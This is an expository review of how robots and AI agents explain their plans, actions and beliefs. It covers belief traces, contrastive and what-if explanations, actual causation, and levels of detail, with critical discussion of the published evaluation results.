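Two blocking rules match the root. The robot isn't holding anything at step 0, so it drops the rule about having a full hand. The other rule applies because the cube is below the cylinder. One state rule derives "below" from "above", and another derives "above" from "on". The trace ends there because the only rule that could explain how the cylinder got onto the cube requires the robot to have put it there at an earlier step, and step 0 is the first. The robot answers that it observed the green cylinder on the white cube at step 0.

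A trace can also end in one of the robot's own actions. Later in the same scene, the robot put the white cube on the green cylinder. When a person asked why it had not then picked up the cylinder, it answered that the white cube was on it. The person asked why it believed that, and it answered that it had put the cube there. The robot could link this belief to its action only because it had learned, during the trials, the causal rule that putting A down on B makes A be on B.

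Some rules have several literals in the body, and the robot needs all of them to support its conclusion. For example, one of Sridharan's traces starts from the belief that an object is unstable. The robot believes this because the object has a small base. It believes the base is small because the object is big, another object is below it, and that object is small. The answer includes these three facts from the end of the trace but leaves out the intermediate step about the small base.

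### Choosing between branches

Often several branches support the same belief. In 2021, the robot picked one of them at random, and its developers left comparing the options for later. By 2023, it picked one of the shortest. This choice can change the answer completely, so it needs a justification.

Every supported branch is a true account of why the belief follows from the program, so if the branches are equally good, the robot can pick one at random without losing anything. However, a person who asks the same question twice may get two different answers and reasonably suspect that one is made up. A random choice can also produce a long answer when a short one was available.

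Random choice could also produce a circular explanation. The robot has a rule that derives "below" from "above" and another that derives "above" from "below". A trace that follows only these two rules goes in a circle. The white cube is below the cylinder because the cylinder is above the cube, and the cylinder is above the cube because the cube is below the cylinder. The solver does not allow circular support, so every belief in an answer set also has a branch that is not circular. But the published procedure for building traces does not check for circles, so a random choice could select a circular branch.

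Picking a shortest branch mostly avoids these problems. It gives more consistent answers, and a branch with a loop is never shorter than the same branch without it. Sridharan also cites psychological research that lists simplicity among the qualities of a good explanation, but the list also includes completeness, which a shorter branch may lack.

The weakness of this approach is that a branch's length depends partly on how the designer wrote the rules. If the designer had derived instability directly from the sizes of the two objects, without mentioning a small base, the branch would have been one rule shorter and the robot more likely to choose it, even though the objects were the same. Preferring short branches also favours uninformative answers. The camera software labels the relation between every pair of objects, so the shortest explanation of a belief about the starting scene will often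 be that the robot observed it.

Neither method works well when two obstacles each make an action impossible. Suppose the robot is holding a ball, the blue block is on top of the purple block, and a person asks why the robot did not pick up the purple block. The shorter branch is probably the one about the ball. If the robot mentions only the ball, the listener may wrongly conclude that it could have picked up the purple block after putting the ball down. Sridharan's procedure for why-not questions collects the literals from every blocking rule that applies, which is the right approach here, but the belief trace then keeps only one branch. The shortest branch is a reasonable default for explaining a belief, but for an impossible action the robot should mention every obstacle, at least when there are only a few.

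### How accurate the tabletop answers were

The developers tested the answers on 40 arrangements of five to seven real objects, including blocks, a pig, a bell pepper and a tennis ball. They gave the robot five goals for each arrangement and asked four questions about each of the 200 resulting plans, for a total of 800 questions. They then did the same with 40 simulated scenes of seven to nine objects, for another 200 plans and 800 questions.

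For the first of the four questions, the robot described its plan. For the second, it justified one action from the plan, which the developers chose at random. For the third, the developers changed one detail of that action at random and asked why the robot could not do the altered action instead. The fourth was about a belief related to the previous two questions. The wording of the third question assumes that the altered action was impossible, so the why-not scores provide little evidence about actions that were possible but pointless.

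The developers compared the literals in each answer with those in the answer they expected, so precision and recall here apply to literals rather than learned rules. For example, if the robot correctly says that the orange block is below the blue one but adds that the blue block is small, the extra literal lowers precision but not recall.

They ran the test with and without rules the robot had learned. The table shows the scores in per cent, without these rules before each arrow and with them after it.

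| Question | Precision, real | Recall, real | Precision, simulated | Recall, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 78.5 → 100 | 67.5 → 100 | 70.8 → 100 | 58 → 100 |
| Why X? | 76.3 → 95.3 | 66.8 → 95.3 | 65.6 → 93.0 | 57 → 93.0 |
| Why not X? | 96.6 → 96.6 | 64 → 100 | 90.5 → 96.4 | 65.2 → 100 |
| Why believe Y? | 96.7 → 99 | 95.6 → 100 | 92.7 → 98.4 | 90.3 → 99.2 |

When the robot answers why-not questions about real scenes, it cannot cite blocking rules it has not learned. It therefore leaves out reasons it should have given, and its recall is only 64%. The reasons it does give come from rules it already has, so its precision is high from the start. Learning the missing rules raises recall to 100% and leaves precision unchanged.

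The belief scores were high even without the learned rules because many of the questions did not depend on them. When the developers removed rules relevant to the robot's current goal, precision and recall were much lower.

The test measures both how good the robot's knowledge is and how well the robot reports it, as the scores for describing the plan show. The robot only has to read the actions out of its answer set, which it can hardly get wrong. Yet its precision without the learned rules was 78.5% in real scenes, probably because the plans themselves differed from the expected ones. About half of the plans made without learned rules failed to reach the goal, and the robot loses marks for a bad plan even if it describes the plan accurately. Most of the improvement in the table could therefore come from the better knowledge.

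This makes the scores with the learned rules more informative about the procedure itself, because the robot then had most of the knowledge it needed. Sridharan reports that the remaining errors were rare and consisted of extra literals. That fits the perfect recall on why-not questions, but recall on "why X" questions was 95.3% in real scenes, so some expected literals must have been missing. Precision and recall were equal for these questions, as they would be if the robot sometimes gave one reason where the developers expected another. This could happen with the blue block, because the procedure finds two true reasons for picking it up. A lower score would then reflect a disagreement about which reason to give.

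The designers supplied the expected answers, and for the 2021 experiments they did so partly by selecting relevant literals automatically. High scores therefore show that the robot usually finds the facts its designers consider relevant. This is a useful check on the program, because a faulty search would produce irrelevant facts or none at all. No users took part, so the experiments did not test whether these are the facts a listener would need. The measure also ignores the wording of the answers, so "Because the blue cube is small" would get full marks if the designers expected only that literal.

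The scores also do not show whether it is better to choose a random branch or a shortest one. The figures reported in 2021 and 2023 are the same apart from rounding, even though the method for choosing a branch had changed. A direct comparison would use both methods to answer the same questions, preferably with people judging the results.

### The household version

Dodampegama and Sridharan adapted the procedure for their household agent, which also has to consider its teammates' actions when it answers a why question.

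| Question | Tabletop robot | Household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why X? | Looks at all later actions | Looks at the action immediately afterwards; for the last action, cites the goal |
| Why not X? | Looks for a blocking rule | If no blocking rule applies, also looks for conditions that the action's effects depend on |
| Why believe Y? | Uses one of the shortest branches | Selects one of the supporting rules, with a full belief trace as an option |

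Citing the goal to explain the last action fills one of the gaps in the tabletop procedure, but an earlier action that achieves part of the goal is still explained by what came next. The description of how the agent answers questions about beliefs gives no criterion for selecting a rule, so it is again unclear which branch to report.

The extra step for why-not questions covers actions that would have had no useful effect. Suppose serving a cake gets breakfast ready only if the cake is hot, and a cake becomes hot in a running microwave. Nothing prevents the agent from serving a cold cake. If someone asks why it did not serve the cake, it can look up what the effect requires, find that the cake was not in a running microwave, and give that as its reason. Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* adds a comparison of plan costs for when this step also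 fails.

Looking only at the next action makes the explanations worse. In the main example, the agent begins by finding a piece of bread that is in the toaster. Asked why, it replies that it had not found the bread yet and wanted to grab it in the next step. The reply comes from a rule that the agent cannot grab something it has not found. It is accurate, but most people would have assumed as much, and it does not mention breakfast. With this method, the tabletop robot would say that it picked up the blue block because it wanted to put it on the table, without mentioning the orange block. Fox and colleagues require an explanation to tell listeners something they do not know, which is a good reason to look further ahead. Dodampegama and Sridharan's pseudo-code does include all later actions, although the accompanying text again refers to those immediately afterwards.

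The procedure can also give a wrong reason when the agent has teammates. It assumes that if an obstacle disappears between one step and the next, the agent's own action removed it. This is safe when a robot acts alone, but in the household several agents act during the same step. Suppose the agent walks to the fridge while the human opens it, and the agent then takes out the milk. The closed door would have prevented the agent from taking the milk, and it opened during the same step as the walk. If asked why the agent walked to the fridge, the procedure would therefore count the closed door as a reason, even though walking does not open doors. To avoid this, the agent would have to check that a causal rule links its action to the change.

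The household agent can also give a new kind of reason, its predictions of what its teammates will do. It predicts using short decision trees learned from examples of their behaviour, and is right about 85% of the time. When a person asks why it did not look for the water glass, it answers that it predicted the human would find it. This answer comes from a blocking rule, which says that the agent does not look for something a teammate has already found. (The published rule contains an extra negation, which would reverse its meaning.) The answer is good because the listener can tell from "predicted" that the reason might be wrong.

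In a variant of the scene, the human takes the bread first, so the agent has to make a new plan that starts with cutlets. When asked why it did not grab the bread, the agent answers that the human was holding it. It words this as a fact about its teammate, where it would otherwise have reported a prediction.

To test the explanations, Dodampegama and Sridharan randomly selected 10 of the 100 household configurations they had used to test teamwork. They asked 32 different questions, divided among four types, about selected steps and scored the literals in the answers as before.

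| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Why X? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why not X? | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Why believe Y? | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What if? | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The agent answered the "why X" questions perfectly, perhaps partly because looking only at the next action leaves fewer reasons to choose from. For why-not and belief questions, more than a tenth of the literals it gave were not in the expected answers. There were only 32 questions, compared with 800 for each set of tabletop scenes, so a few poor answers could account for much of the difference between the rows.

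The standard of comparison was also different, because the expected literals came from saved answer sets, which record what the agent believed and planned in each configuration. This test checks faithfulness better than the tabletop one because it compares the answers with the agent's own beliefs. Someone still had to decide which of those beliefs belonged in each answer. In *Explainable Agency in Ad hoc Collaboration between Humans and Embodied AI*, Dodampegama and Sridharan measured precision and recall against all the literals they expected the explanation to include.

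The 2026 results should not count as new evidence. In 2024, Dodampegama and Sridharan reported testing an earlier version of the agent with the same numbers of configurations and questions, and the scores were exactly the same. That version learned to predict the human from 100 examples of behaviour, compared with 1,000 for the later one, and did not use a language model to anticipate future chores. The scores therefore cannot show whether any of the later changes made the explanations better or worse.

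The "human" in these experiments was a logic program with preferences, such as toasting the bread before preparing the cereal. Dodampegama and Sridharan say that involving a real person would have been infeasible because they needed enough trials for statistically significant results. This is a fair reason for simulating the human in the teamwork experiments, which covered 100 daily routines of several chores each, but a weak one for leaving people out of the explanation test, since a volunteer could read 32 answers in a few minutes and say which ones helped.

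## Causes, alternatives and what-if questions

When the tabletop robot gives a reason, people will usually take it for a cause, and often it is. If the robot says that it could not pick up a block because another block was on top, the upper block did make the action impossible. But a derivation can also run from effect to cause. In the encyclopedia example, seeing the book in the study gave the robot a good reason to believe that it had been there all along, but seeing the book did not cause it to be there. A belief trace lists the robot's reasons for believing something, so finding causes takes a further test.

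### When two obstacles block the same action

The robot could not pick up the purple block because it was holding a ball and the blue block was on top of the purple one, but its belief trace includes only one of these obstacles.

Under the standard legal test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred but for that event. If the robot's hand had been empty, the blue block would still have been in the way, and if the blue block had been elsewhere, the hand would still have been full. Neither obstacle passes the test, so taken literally it implies that nothing stopped the robot.

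Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles such cases, and updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revised it again. All three versions describe a situation using variables and equations that determine one variable's value from the values of others. The purple block example needs three variables, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: `H` (the hand is full), `C` (the block is covered) and `B` (picking it up is impossible). The equation is `B = max(H, C)`, and in the actual situation all three variables are 1.

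A set of facts `X = x` is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other values `x′` for `X`, and a set of other variables `W` held at values `w`, such that the outcome does not occur when `X = x′` and `W = w`.
3. No smaller part of `X` meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in the values they allow for `W`. In 2001 and 2005, Halpern and Pearl allowed values that the variables did not actually have, provided the original facts would still produce the outcome. We can therefore suppose that the hand was empty. Uncovering the block would then make the action possible, so `C = 1` is a cause. By the same argument, `H = 1` is a cause too. In 2015, Halpern allowed `W` only its actual values. With the hand still full, uncovering the block does not make the action possible. Both facts must change, so the cause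 is the pair, and each fact is part of a cause.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, so he tries only to show that a definition is useful. The 2015 version is the most useful for a robot because it counts the pair of obstacles as the cause, and a listener who hears about the pair knows that both had to be removed. If the listener hears only that the full hand "was a cause", they may expect that emptying it would have helped.

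The 2015 version also distinguishes this case from one in which two facts are both needed. By default, the robot treats a large block on a small one as unstable. If no other rule applies, changing the size of either block would remove that conclusion, so each size is a separate cause. In general, facts in the body of a single rule are separate causes. When two rules both apply, each contributes part of the cause.

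The robot could use this to build its answer by collecting every blocking rule that applies, then looking for sets of facts that include at least one fact from each rule's body and no unnecessary facts. This works as long as the facts can change independently and changing them doesn't make another blocking rule apply. For the purple block, the only such set is the full hand and the blue block on top, so the robot should answer, "My hand was full and the blue block was on the purple one, and either would have stopped me."

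The one-branch answer is still not false, because it gives a cause under Wright's NESS test, though it leaves out the other one. Under this test, which comes from law, a fact is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of facts that was sufficient for the outcome. The facts that satisfy the body of a blocking rule are a sufficient set, so each of them passes the test unless the rule contains a superfluous condition, as some of the robot's learned rules do. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proved that causes under a version of this test are always single facts, and gave conditions under which the test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition.

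Equations alone are not always enough to identify causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin never added the poison. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison. This equation has the same form as the one for the purple block, so the antidote is part of a cause of the survival, although most people would say that it did nothing. Halpern therefore adds defaults about what normally happens and ignores imagined situations that are less normal than what occurred, or that cannot be compared with it. These include the situation in which the coffee is poisoned. A robot that already reasons with defaults has some of the information this requires.

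A causal test would also correct the household agent's mistake of treating its walk to the fridge as a cause of the door opening, because the door would have opened without the walk.

### The alternative behind the question

People who ask "why did you do that?" often have a particular alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

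The tabletop robot can likewise answer the wrong question. If it says it put the blue block on the table to free its hand, that does not help someone who wanted to know why it chose the table over the top of the red block.

Tim Miller argued in a 2019 review of social science research on explanation that why questions typically have a foil, an alternative to the thing being asked about. To check whether this holds for plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were why questions. They classed 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%) as asking "why A rather than B?" about a specific decision.

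| Form of the question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not in it? | 75 |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than in it? | 17 |
| Why this time or order, rather than another? | 24 |
| No foil, or not about the plan | 17 |

The 89.9% figure overstates how often people have a definite alternative in mind. Any question about a chosen action fits the form in the first row, because the foil is just not taking that action. The next three rows are better evidence of definite alternatives, and their 76 questions (45%) are still far too many for a robot to ignore.

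### Putting the foil into the plan

If the foil was possible but the robot chose something else, as with the pig or the top of the red block, no blocking rule applies, so the robot has nothing to cite.

Fox and colleagues suggested treating the conversation between a person and a planner as a process of adding constraints and exploring alternatives. Krarup and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, worked this out in detail.

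1. The person chooses a form of question and fills in the action, such as "Why is picking up the pig not in the plan?"
2. The software turns the foil into a constraint. To force an action into the plan, it invents a fact that only this action can make true, and adds that fact to the goal.
3. The original planner solves the new problem.
4. The software checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
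5. The person sees the two plans side by side, with their costs and differences, and can ask another question about either.

If the goal on the tabletop is to have the ball on the orange block and the blue block is in the way, different foils lead to different plans.

| Foil | Shortest plan | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the robot's own plan) | Pick up blue, put it on the table, pick up the ball, put it on orange | 4 |
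| Pick up the pig at some point | The same four actions, then pick up the pig | 5 |
| Pick up the pig first | Pick up the pig, put it down, then the same four actions | 6 |
| Put blue on the red block | Pick up blue, put it on red, pick up the ball, put it on orange | 4 |

The robot can now say that starting with the pig would have taken six actions instead of four. The last row shows that if nothing is on the red block, the block was as good a place as the table. The truthful answer is then that the robot had no reason to prefer either, and a procedure that always looks for a reason could not give that answer.

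In a warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. The planner has Jerry carry both, which takes 20.003 minutes. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a person might well ask why Tom does not load it. If the planner has to include that action, the plan takes 23.502 minutes. The person can tell from the two times that the suggestion is worse, but has to read the plans to see why. A robot cannot set up a shelf while holding a pallet, so Tom has to prepare the destination shelf first and then come back for the pallet. Jerry then has to wait for Tom to get out of the way before delivering the other pallet.

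The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way that misses the questioner's point, as when it picks up the pig after the work is done. Krarup and colleagues ran into this with the question of why Tom did not set up shelf 4. In the first alternative plan, which took 23.004 minutes, Tom set up the shelf but nobody used it. The researchers then required that setting up the shelf contribute to a goal. The new plan took 29.003 minutes and met this requirement, but it still made no sensible use of the shelf, because Tom only put a pallet on it and immediately picked it up again.

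Replanning has two further limits. Many planners do not guarantee the best plan, so a longer alternative may show only that the planner failed to find a shorter one. And if the foil makes the problem unsolvable, replanning does not explain why. Blocking rules work well in that case, so a robot should look for one first and replan only if it finds none.

The comparison is also made after the fact. The robot may never have considered the pig until somebody mentioned it, so "I rejected that plan because it was longer" could be false. "That plan would have been longer" is true, and it accurately reflects the robot's criterion for choosing plans if the planner minimises length.

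### Describing how two plans differ

A person comparing two long plans still has to find the differences that matter. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues automated this step in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (2025), and a journal version followed in 2026. Their robot uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations. They extended it with three qualities of plans (cost, expected duration and number of tasks) and relations such as "is cheaper plan than".

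In one example, a person asks for a drink without saying which. Bringing tea takes 6 tasks and 27 seconds, while bringing cola takes 8 tasks and 59 seconds. The robot calls one plan better only if it is better on every quality. If one plan has a lower cost and the other is faster, the robot draws no overall conclusion. This rule is cautious, but it leaves out the trade-offs people are most likely to ask about. The designers say users could supply their own criterion, for instance by giving cost more weight.

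An algorithm called ACXON builds the explanation by retrieving facts about both plans, deleting those the plans share, and joining the rest into sentences with words such as "while". One explanation begins, "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'." The content is clear enough, and a language model could improve the wording.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared ACXON with their earlier algorithm, which describes each plan separately, on 30 pairs of plans from three planning-competition domains. They estimated how long each explanation would take to say aloud at 160 words a minute, for three levels of detail.

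| Detail | Separate descriptions | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between the plans only | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Plus each plan's tasks and qualities | 171 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Plus facts about those tasks and qualities | 783 seconds | 259 seconds |

At the lowest level, ACXON takes longer than the baseline because the baseline explanation includes only the fact that both things are plans. At the highest level, ACXON reduces the number of facts from about 306 to 91, but the explanation still lasts more than four minutes, which the researchers acknowledge is longer than people want to listen. They suggest including only the plans' qualities, which cuts the drinks example from 15 facts to 7.

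These measurements cover length and reading difficulty, but no listeners took part, so it is unknown whether anyone understood the robot's choice better. The test pairs also came from different planning problems, such as tea and cola, so the two plans in a pair had different goals. To answer "why not do it my way?", a robot would first have to create a second plan that is forced to include the user's alternative (the foil). It could then use ACXON to describe how the two plans differ.

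### What-if answers by simulation

Replanning assumes that the robot controls everything that happens, but when the robot has teammates, the outcome of a different action also depends on what they do. Dodampegama and Sridharan's household agent therefore answers what-if questions by simulating the household.

1. It starts from the most recently observed state.
2. It predicts its teammate's next action and works out its own.
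3. It simulates both actions, and repeats the process until it reaches the step in the question.
4. It replaces one action at that step with the action the person asked about.
5. It simulates one more step and reports the resulting state.

In the breakfast example, the agent predicts that the human will grab the water glass at step 2. Someone asks what would happen if the human grabbed the cutlets instead, and the agent answers that the cutlets would be in the human's hands at step 3. The questioner could have worked that out, and a more useful answer would be that the agent had planned to pick up the cutlets itself at step 5 and would now have to do something else. To give that answer, the agent would have to continue both versions of the future for several steps, replan in each, and report where they differ.

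Errors are more likely to build up in longer simulations. If errors were independent, the agent, which predicts the human with 85% accuracy, would have about a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of getting four predictions in a row right. With three equally predictable teammates, it would need 12 correct predictions to look four steps ahead, and the chance would fall to about 14%. Some mistakes won't affect the answer, but others will make later predictions worse because the agent then predicts from a state that never occurs. Comparing two simulated futures doesn't solve the problem if both start from the same mistaken state.

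The perfect precision of the what-if answers in the household test is weak evidence on this point, because an answer that accurately reports a wrong forecast could still match the agent's saved answer sets. A better test would record what the teammate then did. Until then, the agent should at least start such answers with "I predict", as it does when it explains why it left the water glass to the human.

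### Causal models under noise and over time

Most of these questions, which Dodampegama and Sridharan call counterfactual, concern the future. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) applies to robots Pearl's distinction between seeing (what can I infer from this observation?), doing (what will happen if I do X?) and imagining (what would have happened if I had done X, given what actually happened?). The household agent's simulation answers questions about doing.

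If nothing is random and the robot knows the starting state, it can answer a what-if question about the past by rerunning events with one action changed. If there is noise, it must also use what actually happened as evidence about conditions it could not see.

Suppose a robot grips a cup by the rim and drops it. A person asks whether the robot would have dropped the cup if it had gripped it by the handle. One cup in five is wet. The chances of a slip are as follows.

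| | Rim | Handle |
|---|---|---|
| Wet cup | 90% | 30% |
| Dry cup | 10% | 5% |

A fresh simulation gives a 10% chance of a slip with the handle (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05). But the cup did slip, which raises the probability that it was wet from 20% to 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26). With that figure, the chance of a slip with the handle is 22%. A robot that ignores this evidence therefore understates the handle's risk for this cup by more than half.

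A causal model supports this kind of reasoning because it keeps the hidden conditions separate from the action. It can also cover sequences of decisions if it has a copy of each variable for each time step, much as the tabletop robot's literals have step numbers. The cup's wetness at one step can then help explain a slip several steps later.

In *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) develop methods that use causal models to generate counterfactual explanations for robots that operate among people, where the reasons for an action may lie in a series of earlier decisions and the robot's information is noisy. They also treat explaining as an interaction, in which the robot has to interpret the question correctly before it can use a causal model to answer. In their 2024 system, a robot decided when to start interactions with people in a group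 and explained those decisions counterfactually in real time.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, deals with self-driving cars whose decision-making is opaque. In the main example, a car is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in, and it brakes hard. Montese's method does not use equations of Halpern's kind. It builds a graph from observations of the car, in which each node is a type of situation `s` and each link has a probability

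```
P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)
```

Here `P(a | s)` is how often the car takes action `a` in situation `s`, and `P(s′ | s, a)` is how often situation `s′` follows. A researcher lists desires the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and defines each as taking a certain action in a certain kind of situation. The car's "intention" is the probability that it will fulfil a desire from its current situation, summed over all paths in the graph. The car's stopping can then be explained by its high intention to avoid collisions and the fact that stopping served that intention.

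This number reflects both what the car tends to choose and what is likely given the road conditions. A car stuck in traffic has a high "intention" to stop, regardless of its goal. Montese's ongoing work adds a "potential intention", the highest value the car could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. An intention of 0.3 with a potential of 0.9 means the car could do more to fulfil the desire, while 0.3 for both means it is already doing all it can. Montese hopes to use such comparisons to work out a car's priorities over time, so that the car could explain that it had meant to change lanes safely and put safety first once the other vehicle appeared.

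The graph records how the car behaves. A high value shows that this behaviour usually leads to a certain result, not that anything in the car's software represents that result as an aim. Engineers could rerun the scene in a simulator without the other vehicle. If the car then changed lanes normally, they would know that the other vehicle had caused the braking, but not whether the software ranks safety above changing lanes.

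## Choosing the level of detail

A robot can cite the right cause and still give an unhelpful answer because the level of detail is wrong. If an office robot has put a book in the study, a colleague who wants the book only needs to know the room, while an engineer checking the robot's navigation may want the grid cell. Sridharan and Meadows worked out how a robot could adjust its answers to such needs. They tried their approach on two simulated robots, one that delivers books and cups in an office and one that bakes biscuits, and they based it on five principles:

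1. An explanation should fit the question and the task, at a suitable level of detail.
2. The robot should be able to describe its decisions, its beliefs, its strategies and the experience behind them, even while it is working.
3. As little of the explanation software as possible should depend on one task or setting.
4. The robot should consider what people understand and how they respond.
5. The robot should explain itself using knowledge that it can revise after new observations.

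When someone asks the baking robot what it has learned about chopping, it follows the fifth principle by answering that it has to hold a knife, that the ingredient has to be in front of it, and that chopping sometimes fails if the ingredient is not butter. Sridharan and Meadows give a dialogue like this for each principle and describe how a robot that ignored the principle might fail. Without the first principle, for instance, it might say only "I moved somewhere." These failures are hypothetical, so the dialogues show that a robot can follow the principles, but not how much each one improves its explanations.

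### Three kinds of detail

Sridharan and Meadows place every explanation on three axes. They call the first one "representation abstraction", which is the resolution of the description.

| Axis | What it controls | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | How finely the answer divides the world | Rooms and cups | Grid cells and cup handles |
| Specificity | How many considerations it mentions | How crowded the corridors were | Also the robot's energy, its ability to move safely, and its aims |
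| Verbosity | How fully it reports them | The last action and how it achieved the goal | Every action, with its conditions and effects |

In principle, a robot can vary how precisely it describes locations separately from how much of its plan it reports. It could recount a whole plan with every condition and effect while mentioning only rooms, or it could report just its last action, down to the cell. Specificity and verbosity are harder to separate. If the robot adds the conditions of each action to its account, it reports the plan more fully, but it may also introduce a new consideration, such as its battery being charged. In the working system, a request for more detail raises both, so the user cannot ask for more reasons without also getting a longer report.

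### One delivery at two resolutions

In one example, the office robot has taken a programming book to the study and then brought a robotics book from the study to an engineer in the office. A person asks it to describe its plan, then asks for more detail.

| First answer | More detailed answer |
|---|---|
| Moved to the study | Moved to cell c2 of the study, and later to cell c4 |
| Put a small programming book on the table | Put down a small programming book with a hard cover |
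| Picked up a large robotics book | Picked up the large robotics book, which has a soft cover, by its spine |
| Moved to the office | Moved back to cell c2 of the study, and later to cell c7 of the office |
| Gave the book to the engineer | Gave the book to the engineer |

The request for more detail moved the robot to a finer resolution. In the published instructions, such a request selects a coarser one, which must be a mistake. The robot can also give reasons at this finer resolution. When the person asks why it moved to cell c4, it answers that it had to get the robotics book from the table, and that the table is in that cell.

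Some of the added details are more useful than others. Mentioning the spine lets the listener know how the robot held the book. The soft cover explains nothing unless it affected the grip, and the robot does not say whether it did.

### Refinement and zooming

The robot needs both descriptions to act. It plans in terms of rooms and whole objects, but it needs more than to be in the same room as a book to pick it up, and it may have no sensor that directly detects which room it is in. Its designers therefore refine the first description into a second, with actions the robot can carry out and facts it can check. Sridharan and colleagues took the idea from Edsger Dijkstra, who proposed writing programs by starting with a rough specification and refining it step by step.

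The fine description keeps the coarse vocabulary and adds a finer counterpart for each term that needs one, marked here with an asterisk:

```
move*(robot, C) causes loc*(robot, C)
loc(A, P) if loc*(A, C), component(C, P)
```

Under the first rule, moving to cell C puts the robot in cell C. The second links the two resolutions. If A is in cell C, and C is part of room P, then A is in room P. When asked for the effects of moving to cell c4, the robot therefore answers that it is in the cell and in the study. Objects are divided into parts in the same way, so a cup's handle and base are components of the cup. The designers also add test actions, which the robot uses to check whether a fine-resolution statement is true.

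Sridharan and colleagues proved that every change in the coarse description corresponds to at least one path of fine steps, which starts at a refinement of the state before the change and ends at a refinement of the state after it. For example, "The robot moves from the office to the kitchen" corresponds to at least one sequence of moves between cells.

Searching the whole fine description for such a path soon becomes impractical. Four rooms of 100 cells each make 400 cells, and any object could be in any of them. The robot therefore zooms in on the part that matters for one coarse action at a time. For moving from the office to the kitchen, the smaller description includes the robot, those two rooms, their 200 cells, and the actions for moving and testing. It leaves out the other rooms, the books, and the rules about picking things up. The proof also covers this smaller description, so zooming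 in does not lose the path.

The main benefit for explanations is that the coarse and fine accounts are consistent. If the robot says at the fine resolution that it was in cell c4, the linking rule ensures that it also believes it was in the study. If its coarse account includes a move to the kitchen, the fine description contains some way of making that move.

However, the proof guarantees a path only from some fine version of the starting state, which may not be the cell the robot is in. It also shows only what is possible under the rules, and a real gripper can still slip. Most importantly for explanation, the guarantee covers changes but not reasons, so a reason in the fine description may have no counterpart in the coarse one.

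### When the reason exists only at the fine level

Suppose the robot grips a cup by its base and the cup slips. The robot tries again with the handle and succeeds. A person asks why it needed two attempts.

The coarse description has words for picking up and holding a cup, but none for its base or handle. With it, the robot can at best answer that it tried again because it was not holding the cup after the first attempt, which the person could already see. With the finer description, the robot can answer that it first gripped the base, found that it was not holding the cup, and then gripped the handle. The person then knows to leave the cup with its handle facing the robot.

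Even this answer doesn't explain why the base slipped. To explain that, the robot would need a rule connecting slipping with, say, smooth surfaces. Without one, the explanation ends with an observation, as many of the tabletop robot's belief traces do.

To hear about the base, the person would have to ask Sridharan and Meadows's robot for more detail. The robot would then recount the whole delivery at the fine resolution, including every cell it crossed, because it cannot yet limit an explanation to some of its observations. The robot already zooms when it acts, using the fine description for one coarse action at a time. If it also zoomed when it explained, it could report the delivery in terms of rooms and cups and go into detail only about the failed grip.

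Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, advise against combining levels in this way. They propose that each message stay at one level, either the immediate action, the short-term plan or the long-term goal, but they have not tested this design. It makes sense for a warning light, which people have to understand at a glance, but it is too strict for explanations. "I brought your cup late because its base slipped out of my gripper" is a better answer because it links a goal to a detail of one grip.

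### Shortening a recipe

At first, the baking robot describes every object in full, with phrases such as "metallic silver medium baking tray", and reports each time it opened or closed the oven. A person asks for a concise and relevant description, then for an even more concise one, and the resolution stays the same throughout.

After the first request, most of the steps remain, but the robot replaces its descriptions with the names its program uses, such as "bowl5" for the bowl of cocoa. After the second request, it combines the pouring and mixing into one step and leaves out handling the oven door. Only five actions remain: preheating the oven, mixing five ingredients, scraping the mixture onto the tray, baking it and putting the tray on the table.

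Both changes shorten the answer, but only the second helps the listener. Most people can work out that the robot opened the oven before it put the tray in, but nobody can tell by looking at the table which bowl is bowl5. Sridharan and Meadows acknowledge that answers low in both specificity and verbosity can be confusing. The recipe shows that whether they are depends on which words the robot cuts. It would be better for the robot to keep one attribute that identifies the object, such as the color in "the yellow bowl", and drop the rest.

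### How long an explanation takes to compute

Because the number of fine steps grows quickly with the number of cells, Sridharan and Meadows checked that the robot could still answer in reasonable time. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in the office, with either 4 or 100 cells per room and three levels of detail, varying the starting state, the goal and the questions. The table shows the average time to construct an explanation, excluding the time spent on planning and acting.

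| Cells per room | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00014 | 0.00025 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.00041 | 0.0154 | 0.232 |

The reported times have no unit, but they are almost certainly in seconds. If they were in milliseconds, the fastest answers would have taken only about 340 processor cycles on the 2.4 GHz laptop. If they are in seconds, even the slowest combination took less than a quarter of a second, which is fast enough for conversation.

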